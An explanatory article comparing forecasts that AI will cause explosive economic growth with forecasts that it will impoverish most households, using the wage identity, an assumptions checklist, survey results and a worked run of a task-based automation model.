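# Reconciling forecasts of explosive AI growth with forecasts of mass impoverishment

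## The two kinds of forecast and the terms needed to compare them

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do a growing share of paid work, and economists, AI developers and professional forecasters disagree widely about what will follow. Some expect explosive growth, in which total output grows about ten times faster than in recent decades. Others expect mass impoverishment, in which most households end up with less than they have now. Forecasters on both sides often start from the same premise, that machines will take over most or all human work. Some people predict rapid growth and mass joblessness together, although fast growth has usually meant plenty of work and rising pay.

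Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known example. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he sketched a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows 10 percent a year, the budget is balanced, "and 20% of people don't have jobs". He presented only the job losses as a forecast, saying AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar positions and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. At Davos in January 2026 he described a milder version, with growth of 5 to 10 percent and unemployment of 10 percent, and said the world had almost never seen such a combination, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth*. Economists at Anthropic have since built a model that also combines fast growth with high unemployment at its extreme end, described in *Economic Scenarios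 for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

### Forecasts of explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, count growth as explosive when the world's real output in a year exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak means that if a disaster halves output, a rebound to the old level does not count as explosive growth. An economy growing 30 percent a year doubles in under three years, compared with thirty-five years at 2 percent.

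Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth rests mainly on the possibility that AI could substitute for workers. Today investment can buy more machines but not more workers, so the supply of labor limits output. If AI systems could do workers' jobs, investment could expand the labor supply too, the extra output would pay for more AI systems, and growth would accelerate. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at about even, but caution against confidence in that estimate, partly because it depends on using economic models well outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

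People in and around the AI companies tend to forecast faster growth and earlier dates. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) lists several of their forecasts. Amodei predicts 10 to 15 percent a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts 30 percent or more within a decade, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as 100 percent a year. Amodei's figure is faster than any rich country has sustained but falls short of explosive growth by the 130 percent test. Moll and Imas, both economists, accept that AI capabilities are exploding but still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. Their own baseline is 4 to 5 percent.

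### Forecasts of impoverishment

Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, has made the plainest forecast of mass impoverishment. He told the Financial Times in September 2025 that rich people will use AI to replace workers, and that the result will be massive unemployment, a huge rise in profits, and "a few people much richer and most people poorer" (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*). He didn't say how large these changes would be or when they would happen, and he said in the same interview that nobody knows what is going to happen and that people who claim to know are being silly.

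Economists had worked out a mechanism years earlier. In 2012 Sachs and Kotlikoff, in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, modeled an economy in which smart machines push down the wages of young, unskilled workers. Those workers then save less and invest less in their own skills. The next generation starts out in an economy with less capital and training, which lowers its wages further, and each generation may end up worse off than the one before. The model is highly stylized, with only two periods of life, so it shows that such a spiral is possible but gives little idea of how likely it is. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues reached a similar result in *Robots Are Us* in 2015. They found that, under some conditions, people who lose good work to machines cannot buy what the machines make, and everyone is worse off in the long run. Both teams found that well-designed redistribution prevents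 the loss. In a more recent version, the Citrini Research scenario in Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*, demand collapses within about two years.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett (2025), a researcher then writing for the research group Epoch AI, put the chance that human wages will fall below the minimum needed to stay alive at roughly one in three within twenty years and two in three within a century. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He added that his forecast concerned wages, not welfare.

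Impoverishment in the strict sense, which economists also call immiseration, is an absolute fall in the real income of most households. A household suffers only a relative loss if its income rises from $60,000 to $70,000 while national income doubles, because it has become richer but its share of the total has shrunk. People may reasonably object to that, since relative position affects political influence and the price of housing, but it does not make them poor. The choice of baseline can also cause confusion. Economists usually measure the effect of AI against the no-AI path, the course the economy would have followed without it. If a household's income would have grown by 10 percent on that path but grows by 5 percent with AI, AI has lowered its income relative to the baseline, but the household is still better off than it was.

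Most economists make neither forecast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected US growth of about 2.5 percent a year. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, they forecast growth of 3.5 percent a year, with the share of adults in the labor force falling from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050 and the wealthiest tenth of households holding 80 percent of all wealth. So these economists also expect faster growth from AI to come with less work and more inequality, but on a much smaller scale than the two forecasts describe.

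### Output, shares and the real wage

The economist Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise productivity by a total of 0.71 percent over ten years, while scenarios by another economist, Anton Korinek, have gross domestic product (GDP) growing by as much as 18 percent in a single year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the difference at 25-fold, but this compares a ten-year gain with a one-year gain. Acemoglu's projection comes to about 0.07 percent per year, so the gap is closer to 250-fold, and even that compares productivity with GDP.

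Output, or GDP, is the total value of the goods and services an economy produces, as Korinek explains on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A bakery that turns $200,000 of flour and power into $500,000 of bread adds $300,000 to GDP. Output per worker is GDP divided by the number of workers.

Every dollar of output is also a dollar of income for someone. The labor share is the fraction of this income that goes to people for their work, and the capital share is the rest, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and land. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts the labor share in the United States at about 60% and the capital share at about 40%.

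The real wage is pay measured by what it can buy. It is unchanged if pay and prices both double, and it doubles if pay stays the same while AI halves the price of everything workers buy.

### Tasks, complements and substitutes

Economists who model automation mostly treat a job as a bundle of tasks, because machines rarely take over a whole job at once. In Anthropic's example of a nurse, AI cannot bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions. This is augmentation, in which AI makes a person faster or better at a task. AI may also chart a patient's vital signs without the nurse, which is automation. It may create new tasks too, such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency. Whether the nurse's pay rises or falls depends on the mix of these effects and on how readily the tasks can replace one another.

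Two inputs are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable, as when a firm with idle drivers buys a second truck. They are substitutes when one can replace the other, as a self-driving truck can replace a driver. The elasticity of substitution measures where a pair of inputs falls between these two cases. For capital and labor, it is the percentage by which the ratio of capital to labor rises when capital becomes one percent cheaper relative to labor.

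When machines become cheaper relative to wages, the labor share rises if the elasticity is below one and falls if it is above one. Suppose they become 10 percent cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms use only about 5 percent more machinery per worker, so they spend less on machines relative to wages. With an elasticity of 2, they use over 20 percent more, so they spend more. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023), a review of the theoretical literature, puts the current elasticity between capital and labor at no more than one. Its central question is whether AI will raise the elasticity far enough above one for capital to drive growth by itself. If AI does, growth accelerates sharply and the labor share falls toward zero.

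### The wage identity

It might seem to follow that wages must collapse. They need not, and simple accounting shows why. Write Y for output, L for the number of workers, w for the average real wage and s for the labor share. The labor share is total pay divided by output:

s = wL / Y

Rearranging gives the wage as the labor share times output per worker, w = s × (Y/L). In logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum, the changes add up:

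change in ln w = change in ln (Y/L) + change in ln s

If output per worker is $150,000 and the labor share is 60 percent, the average wage is $90,000. If AI then raises output per worker by a third, to $200,000, while the labor share falls by a quarter, to 45 percent, the average wage is still $90,000, because the two changes cancel (+0.288 and −0.288 in logarithms). The owners of capital receive the entire gain of $50,000 per worker. Something very close to this happens to total labor income in the extreme Anthropic scenario, where output ends 32.4 percent above the no-AI path and the labor share drops to 45.2 percent.

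The identity also shows how far the labor share must fall for rapid growth and falling wages to occur together. If output per worker grows 10 percent a year for ten years, it rises 2.6-fold, and the average wage falls only if the labor share drops from 60 percent to below about 23 percent. At 30 percent a year, output per worker rises almost fourteenfold, and the labor share must drop below about 4.4 percent. Models of full automation do send the share toward zero, which is why Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages "may rise or fall". The identity holds either way, so it cannot settle which will happen. But a forecaster who predicts a wage collapse alongside explosive growth has to defend a particular, very low labor share.

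It also describes an average, and only among people who have work. A flat average can hide a steep fall for office workers and a rise for electricians.

### Three quantities that forecasters mix up

Depending on the measure, Amodei's 2025 scenario could accurately be described as a boom, a period of stagnant pay or a collapse in earnings. If the economy grows 10 percent a year for five years and a fifth of workers lose their jobs, output rises 61 percent and output per remaining worker doubles. Amodei gave no figure for the labor share, but if it halves from 60 to 30 percent, the average wage of those still employed hardly changes. Total wages fall by about a fifth because fewer people earn them, while income from capital nearly triples.

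None of those figures measures household income, which is wages, plus income from property and investments, plus pensions and other government payments, minus taxes. In this example, a retired couple with shares does well, and a laid-off clerk with no savings does very badly unless the government helps.

GDP, wages and household income are different quantities, and most apparent contradictions between the forecasts come from comparing a claim about one with a claim about another.

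| Forecast | Quantity | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | World output | About even odds of explosive growth before 2100 |
| Barnett | Wages | One-in-three chance of a fall below subsistence within 20 years |
| Barnett and colleagues | Wages and household income | Wages collapse while most people become much richer |
| Hinton | Household income | Most people become poorer |
| Sachs and Kotlikoff | Well-being of successive generations | Each may be worse off than the last |

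The entry for Barnett and colleagues refers to *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), in which the researchers who made the growth forecast and the wage forecast combine the two. They see no conflict between the forecasts because they expect income from investments and government payments to more than replace lost wages. They have a stake in the matter because they wrote for Mechanize, a company whose declared aim is to bring about full automation as soon as possible. Hinton starts from much the same displacement of workers but expects most people to lose. This is a real disagreement about who will own the capital and how much governments will redistribute.

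Sachs and Kotlikoff's model conflicts more fundamentally with explosive growth. In it, the young inherit less capital than their parents did, whereas explosive growth requires capital to accumulate very quickly. Both cannot happen in the same economy at the same time, so better accounting cannot reconcile them.

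## Restating each forecast as a set of assumptions

Comparing forecasts that describe different economies, such as Sachs and Kotlikoff's downward spiral and explosive growth, requires writing down what each forecaster assumed. Many forecasters don't state all of their assumptions. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Tom Cunningham (2025) collected fourteen forecasts in which AI adds from 0.07 to 30 percentage points to annual growth, and he marked the labor share as "not discussed" in eight of them. Those eight can't contradict a prediction of falling wages, because they don't specify how income divides between workers and owners.

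### The checklist

An analyst can recover most of the missing assumptions by answering eight questions about each forecast. Questions 1 to 5 correspond to the AI inputs in Korinek and colleagues' model, which the next section runs. The model's three scenarios (modest, substantial and extreme) give a sense of the range of possible answers to these five questions.

1. How much of the economy's work can AI do, and by when? Korinek and colleagues start from 14 percent of tasks in mid-2026, weighting each task by the pay it earns, and assume 20 to 50 percent by 2030.
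2. How much of that work do people actually do with AI? This is diffusion. They start from 10 percent and assume 20 to 60 percent by 2030.
3. How much does AI cut the cost of a task? Their figures for 2030 run from 26 to 55 percent. If a forecaster expects AI to speed up research as well, and so to raise later gains, note it here.
4. Does AI do the task outright or help a worker do it? They assume that automation accounts for between half and nine-tenths of AI use.
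5. How many new tasks for people appear? They assume one for every two that AI automates in the modest scenario, and none in the extreme one.
6. What date does the forecast describe, and will the economy have finished adjusting by then?
7. What is the comparison: today's level, or the no-AI path?
8. Does the forecaster expect this to happen, or only say what would happen if AI reached a certain level? Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios.

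The answers to questions 1 to 3 multiply together, which helps explain why forecasts differ so much. According to Cunningham's summary, Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect 20 percent of US tasks, that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, and that each automated task saves 27 percent of its labor cost. Firms would therefore automate 4.6 percent of all tasks, which underlies his 0.71 percent productivity gain. The modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues uses almost the same numbers (20, 20 and 26 percent), so it produces almost the same gain, but by 2030 instead of the mid-2030s. Their extreme scenario uses 50, 60 and 55 percent. Each of these is at most three times its modest counterpart, but by their approximate formula the productivity gain is about twenty times as large.

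### Misreadings the checklist catches

In the extreme scenario, the wage in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) ends up 11.5 percent below its no-AI path in 2030. Wages on that path grow 1.67 percent a year, so by 2030 they would have been about 10 percent higher than in 2024. The cognitive wage therefore ends only 2 or 3 percent below its 2024 level, and about 6 percent below its level in mid-2026, before most of the divergence begins. Compared with their earlier pay, workers who keep their jobs lose much less than 11.5 percent, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in that scenario and loses far more. Wages in all other occupations end 34 percent above their no-AI path.

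A falling labor share is even easier to mistake for falling wages. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect that, if AI advances rapidly, the US labor share will fall from about 55 percent to 45 percent by 2050. They also expect median household income, adjusted for inflation, to rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000, compared with $93,175 in their overall forecast, which allows for every possible pace of AI progress. These forecasts are consistent because the economy in the rapid case is 25 percent larger in 2050 than in the overall forecast, so a 45 percent labor share gives workers about 13 percent more total pay than the 50 percent share in the overall forecast. Definitions of the labor share also differ. Korinek and colleagues start from 60 percent, so a forecast of 50 percent is a drop of ten points by their measure and about five by the survey's.

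Comparing a transition with a long-run outcome causes a subtler error. In the "substantial" scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the average wage in 2030 is 1.9 percent above the no-AI path, but it would be 5.5 percent above if capital had fully adjusted. The two figures differ because firms can't build enough machines and data centers by 2030, so the owners of existing capital collect part of the gain in the meantime. With capital scarce enough, the same model gives a wage below the no-AI path. One economist could therefore cite the long-run result that automation does not lower the average wage, while another used the same model to forecast that it will do so by 2030.

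Different time horizons also explain some of the gap between Amodei and the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add about half a percentage point to unemployment during the transition, while Amodei expects a rate of 10 to 20 percent. According to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, the two sides mostly agree that firms will at first hire fewer beginners and lay some people off. They disagree about whether AI will then settle into helping workers or keep improving until it can do nearly all paid work. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes another disagreement, about new work. Optimists expect AI's gains to raise demand for human-centered jobs, while pessimists worry that AI will replace tasks end to end.

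### What economists expect at each level of AI

Karger and colleagues built question 8 into their survey by asking people what they expected overall, and then what they would expect if AI progress turned out to be slow, moderate or rapid. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the results as a working paper in March 2026. The final sample contained 69 economists, 27 people working in the AI industry, 25 working on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a proven record of accuracy, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the experts contacted finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting the sample to correct for this made little difference.

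The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030 as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone uses it. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most tasks and compresses years of research into months or days. The economists on average gave the slow scenario 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The superforecasters leaned slightly more toward slow progress, and the public gave the rapid scenario 18 percent. The survey closed in February 2026, and these odds have probably moved since. A separate panel that month already rated the rapid scenario more likely, although its economic forecasts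 were much the same.

The table shows the median forecasts for 2050 and groups industry and policy respondents together as AI experts. For comparison, US growth averaged 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, labor force participation was 62.6 percent in early 2025, and the richest tenth of households held 71.2 percent of wealth in 2023.

| Forecast for 2050 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
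|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Annual growth, rapid AI | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labor force participation, overall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Labor force participation, rapid AI | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, overall | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, rapid AI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

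Even with rapid AI progress, the economists forecast unemployment of only 6 percent in 2050, compared with 8 percent for the AI experts. Most of the forecast job loss comes from people leaving the labor force, who are not counted as unemployed. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI by comparing the economists' slow and rapid cases.

The respondents had already allowed for AI in their overall forecasts, so those forecasts can't serve as a no-AI baseline. The US Congressional Budget Office expects labor force participation of about 62 percent in 2050, nearly four points above the economists' overall forecast. Subtracting the overall forecast from the rapid-scenario forecast would therefore understate the effect of AI, which is why Karger and colleagues used the slow scenario as their comparison.

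The forecasts also span a wide range around the medians. Under rapid progress, the economists' typical 80 percent range for growth in 2050 runs from 1 to 7 percent a year. Pooling their individual forecasts gives about a one-in-seven chance of participation below 45 percent, which would mean tens of millions of people out of the workforce. Most of these economists doubt that rapid AI progress would lead to an extreme outcome, but they don't rule one out.

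The respondents' written explanations mostly concern how long new technologies take to spread. Karger and colleagues report that many pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Others cited aging populations, trade wars, or the years it takes to build power plants and data centers. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts instead expected AI to drive scientific breakthroughs.

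### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's argument that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics", and test it by breaking down the total spread in the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030. About 79 percent of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI progress, and another 5 percent from their uncertainty about which level will arrive. The rest is disagreement between economists, with 16 percent over the economic effects of a given level of AI and 0.3 percent over how likely each level is. For participation in 2050, disagreement over economic effects accounts for 40 percent of the spread, and disagreement over AI progress for 0.2 percent. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists differ mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

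That conclusion holds for the economists surveyed, but the 0.3 percent partly reflects a belief most of them share, that very capable AI would speed up growth only modestly. Half of them gave the rapid scenario a probability between 6.7 and 20 percent. If rapid progress adds about one point to growth, moving from the bottom to the top of that range changes an overall growth forecast by only 0.13 points. If rapid progress raised growth to 30 percent, the same move would change the forecast by more than three points, and disagreement about AI progress would matter a great deal.

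Cunningham compared published forecasts, which range from Acemoglu's, in which AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks, to those of economists who assume that machines will do everything. These forecasts clearly differ a lot over capability. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios bundle cognitive and physical abilities together, so two people who imagined the same scenario differently would appear to disagree about economics. They add that the historical data shown in the survey may have pulled forecasts toward the past. Cunningham's finding and theirs can both be true, because economists who differ little over the odds of rapid progress can differ a lot from the people building AI.

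### Why growth, job and price forecasts do not fit together

Verschuere and Cameron, who work for the futures trading firm Liminal Capital, blame the conflict on the way economists build their forecasts. One team estimates growth, another jobs and a third prices, each with its own model, and nobody checks whether the results could hold in the same economy. A team might predict large productivity gains without saying whether they go to profits, wages or lower prices. That omission matters for forecasts of impoverishment because if pay stays flat while prices fall 7 or 8 percent, real wages rise by about 8 percent.

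They also complain that forecasters focus on what AI can do now and neglect how fast it spreads and how much of a job it can eventually do. They separate four speeds: how quickly AI becomes able to do a task, how quickly firms hand out the tools, how quickly people reorganize their work around them, and how quickly firms cut staff as a result. In their account, reorganizing work raises productivity, and staff cuts come later. A forecaster who infers job losses from what AI can do, and growth from how little firms have changed so far, will predict a jobs collapse without a boom.

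Verschuere and Cameron derive their forecasts of output, jobs and prices from one model. They estimate the share of each job that AI can complete from start to finish, then apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. If people must still do a fifth of a job, the job can go at most five times as fast. They put the automatable share at about 12 percent in construction, 68 percent in information, technology and finance, and 75 percent in customer service. From these limits they project about $2 trillion of extra US output in the long run, around 20 million lost jobs, and a price level 7 to 8 percent lower. The extra output is under 7 percent of current GDP, which is far from explosive growth.

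These numbers are consistent with one another because they come from one model, but they could still be wrong. Verschuere and Cameron assume that the ceilings do not rise as AI improves, because physical work, regulation and relationships set them. Anyone who expects explosive growth would reject that assumption. The 20 million figure counts jobs eliminated, and Verschuere and Cameron say that how many of those workers find other work depends on how easily employers can hire them. They disclose that their firm may hold positions in AI companies and could benefit if AI-related assets rise in value.

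### Two forecasts on the checklist

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and growth. With its default settings, growth can pass 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of useful tasks, and reaches 30 percent when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of them. When Potlogea and Ho added cautious investors, developers who capture only part of the value they create, and workers who can't change tasks, growth at 40 percent automation was still 12 percent a year, and explosive growth still arrived around full automation. They stress that the model is meant for qualitative lessons and call its default figure of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

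The impoverishment forecast is the baseline scenario of Korinek and Suh (2024), as Cunningham summarizes it. In it, machines take over all tasks within twenty years, growth reaches 18 percent a year, and wages fall by about 85 percent while everyone stays employed. Cunningham doesn't say what level wages fall from, which leaves question 7 partly open. If wages fell 85 percent from today's level while output per worker grew 18 percent a year for ten years, the labor share would be below 2 percent by the wage identity.

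The two forecasts make nearly the same assumptions about automation, so they hardly conflict. GATE assigns all income to a single representative household, so it cannot represent most people becoming poor while total income grows. Korinek and Suh's figure covers only wages.

| Question | GATE, from Potlogea and Ho | Korinek and Suh, from Cunningham |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What AI can do, and by when | Most tasks within two decades | All tasks within twenty years |
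| 2. Diffusion | Not modeled | No separate delay |
| 3. Gain per task | No fixed saving; growth comes from adding AI workers | No fixed saving; plentiful machines replace scarce labor |
| 4. Automation or augmentation | Automation | Automation |
| 5. New tasks | None specified; workers move to tasks AI can't yet do | None once machines can do every task |
| 6. Horizon | About 30% growth by 2035 | Full automation after twenty years |
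| 7. Baseline | World growth of about 3% a year | Growth of about 2% a year; unclear for wages |
| 8. Conditional on | Continued growth in computing power and very large investment | Full automation arriving on schedule |
| Quantity forecast | World output | Output and wages |
| Household income | One household receives everything | Depends on income other than wages |

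## Running one set of automation assumptions through one model

GATE has a single household, so it can't show whether the same automation can cause both fast growth and falling pay. That takes a model that tracks output and wages together, which Korinek and colleagues built for the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic. They released it in September 2026 with an online tool that lets anyone change the inputs. The model covers the United States up to the start of 2030. An analyst can keep the AI assumptions fixed, change one other number, and see whether workers gain or lose.

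### Tasks and two groups of workers

In the model, a task is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and an instance is a single performance of it. Either a person or capital (machines, software and computing power) can carry out an instance, and firms use whichever costs less. Output combines all the instances:

Y = [ Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) × yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here yᵢ is the amount produced of instance i, ωᵢ is its share of spending before AI, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, which makes tasks complements. When AI makes contract reviews cheaper, firms buy more of them but spend less on them in total. The choice of 0.5 falls within a wide range of published estimates, which run from below one to above one.

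The model has two groups of workers, and everyone within a group earns the same wage. One group works in cognitive occupations, which employ 62.4 percent of workers, and AI affects only their tasks. The other group includes everyone else, such as electricians and cooks. The split is crude because it puts teachers, doctors and registered nurses in the cognitive group, although Anthropic names nursing as a job that displaced coders might move into.

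The table gives the 2030 values of the model's five AI inputs, which answer the first five questions on the checklist.

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| m: share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| d: diffusion, the share of those tasks actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| a: saving per task, in logarithms (and as a cut in cost) | 0.30 (26%) | 0.45 (36%) | 0.80 (55%) |
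| ψ: share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| ρ: new tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The starting points come from data, and the 2030 values are assumptions. Korinek and colleagues take the automation share from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. About half of conversations in the chat product look like automation, as does about three-quarters of use through the developer interface. For new tasks, they use US history. New tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, then appeared at about half the pace of automation until 2017. The extreme scenario, in which no new tasks appear, therefore has no precedent in those seventy years.

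Two more settings control how quickly displaced workers find other jobs. One is how effectively they search outside their own group, and the other is how fast the growing occupations advertise jobs. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job moves from one group to the other, which implies that outsiders search about 17 percent as effectively as people already in the group. The substantial scenario lowers this to 8 percent and the extreme one to 4 percent, because managers and professionals have switched less often than office and sales staff, and because switching gets harder when many people try it at once.

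### Working through the substantial scenario

The gain in total factor productivity, meaning the extra output from the same amount of labor and capital, is approximately the labor share times m, d and a. In the substantial scenario it comes to

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 percent. AI performs 12 percent of the work that people used to do (0.30 × 0.40), each piece costs 0.45 log points less, and labor made up 60 percent of all costs. The exact equations give 2.9 percent. The automation share ψ does not appear in this sum, because a given saving adds the same amount to output whether AI does the task or helps a person do it. It affects who receives the gain.

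With competitive markets, everything the economy earns goes to workers or to the owners of capital. The productivity gain must therefore raise the wage w, the rental rate r, or both. The rental rate is the price of using a unit of capital for a year. In this model a machine worth $100 rents for $11.50 a year without AI, of which $5 covers wear and $6.50 is the owner's net return. Weighting each price by its share of income gives

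0.6 × change in ln w + 0.4 × change in ln r ≈ 0.6 × mda

and dividing by 0.6 gives the wage:

change in ln w ≈ mda − ⅔ × change in ln r

All changes are relative to the no-AI path. In the substantial scenario, mda is 0.054, so the average wage would rise about 5.5 percent if the rental rate did not change. Each 1 percent rise in the rental rate lowers the average wage by two-thirds of a percent.

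How far the rental rate rises depends on how much more capital firms want and how readily it appears:

change in ln r ≈ [ mda + ((1 − ρ) − (1 − σ)a) × ψmd / 0.4 ] ÷ (ε + σ/0.6)

The numerator is the extra capital that firms would want at the old price. Part of it (0.054) keeps pace with higher output, and the rest (0.118) does work that people used to do. AI automates 9 percent of labor's tasks (ψmd = 0.09), but new tasks offset a quarter of that, and complementarity offsets a little more because people spend less on the tasks that AI has made cheap. The total is 0.172, so firms would want about 17 percent more capital.

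The ε in the denominator is the capital supply elasticity, the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the rental rate rises by one percent. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3. The 0.83 is how much firms cut back on capital as it gets more expensive. Dividing 0.172 by 3.83 gives 0.045, so the rent on the $100 machine rises to about $12.03. The wage equation then gives 0.054 − 0.030 = 0.024, a 2.4 percent wage increase. The exact equations give 1.9 percent, and the full simulation, which adds unemployment and faster research, gives 2.1 percent.

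The labor share changes for three reasons, one for each term:

change in ln s ≈ −(1 − ρ)ψmd + (1 − σ)ψmda − (1 − σ) × ⅔ × change in ln r

When capital takes over a task, the whole wage bill for that task goes to capital, even if the saving is tiny. This lowers the log of the labor share by 0.068. The tasks that people keep are now expensive compared with the automated ones, and because the two are complements, the tasks people keep take a larger share of spending, which adds back 0.020. Capital also becomes more expensive and takes a larger share of spending, which subtracts 0.015. The total change of −0.062 lowers the labor share from 60 to 56.4 percent, compared with 56.1 percent in the simulation.

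The wage equation does not include the number of tasks that workers lose. Displacement lowers the average wage only by making capital scarce and expensive. If the economy could add any amount of capital at an unchanged price, the average wage would rise by the full productivity gain even if automation replaced workers in half of all tasks.

### The three scenarios in 2030

| Outcome in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
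|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to no-AI path | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the final year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income, relative to no-AI path | | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, relative to no-AI path | | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Average wage, relative to no-AI path | | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
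| Cognitive wage, relative to no-AI path | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, relative to no-AI path | | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Workers as a group gain less from the extreme scenario than from the substantial one, although AI adds almost four times as much to GDP. Anthropic puts US GDP in the extreme scenario at $44.4 trillion in 2030, at 2025 prices, which implies about $33.5 trillion without AI. Workers receive about $20 trillion with or without AI, while the amount going to owners of capital rises from about $13 trillion to about $24 trillion.

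The average wage still rises 9.7 percent because fewer people are working, so the same total is divided among fewer earners. The average also combines very different outcomes for the two groups. AI makes cognitive work plentiful, which raises demand for everything that has to go with it. In Anthropic's example, cheaper designs and faster permits lead to more building projects and more demand for construction workers. If people could switch occupations freely, the two groups would end up earning the same. In the extreme scenario, the exact equations imply that about one worker in seven would have to switch for that to happen. Most of them can't do so by 2030, so workers in the second group are scarce and well paid while many cognitive workers are unemployed.

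### Changing only the supply of capital

Korinek and colleagues reran the substantial and extreme scenarios with different values of ε and left everything about AI unchanged.

| Capital supply elasticity | Substantial: GDP | Substantial: average wage | Extreme: GDP | Extreme: average wage | Extreme: labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3 (baseline) | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
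| 6 | +9.1% | +3.7% | +37.2% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| Infinite | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

GDP rises in every row, but the average wage in the extreme scenario ranges from 9.2 percent below the no-AI path to 30.1 percent above it. With an elasticity of 1, the wage also falls in absolute terms. Without AI, wages would have grown about 6 percent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, so a wage 9.2 percent below that path is about 4 percent below its mid-2026 level. The economy grows by nearly 30 percent over the same period. The same automation assumptions can therefore produce a boom with falling average pay or a bigger boom with rapidly rising pay, depending only on how easily the economy adds capital.

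The elasticity at which workers break even follows from the equations above. Setting the change in the wage to zero and solving for ε gives

ε* ≈ (1/0.6) × [ 0.4 − σ + ψ × ((1 − ρ)/a − (1 − σ)) ]

For the substantial scenario, the bracket is −0.1 + 0.75 × (0.75/0.45 − 0.5) = 0.775, and dividing it by 0.6 gives about 1.3. Below that value, the average wage ends up lower than on the no-AI path.

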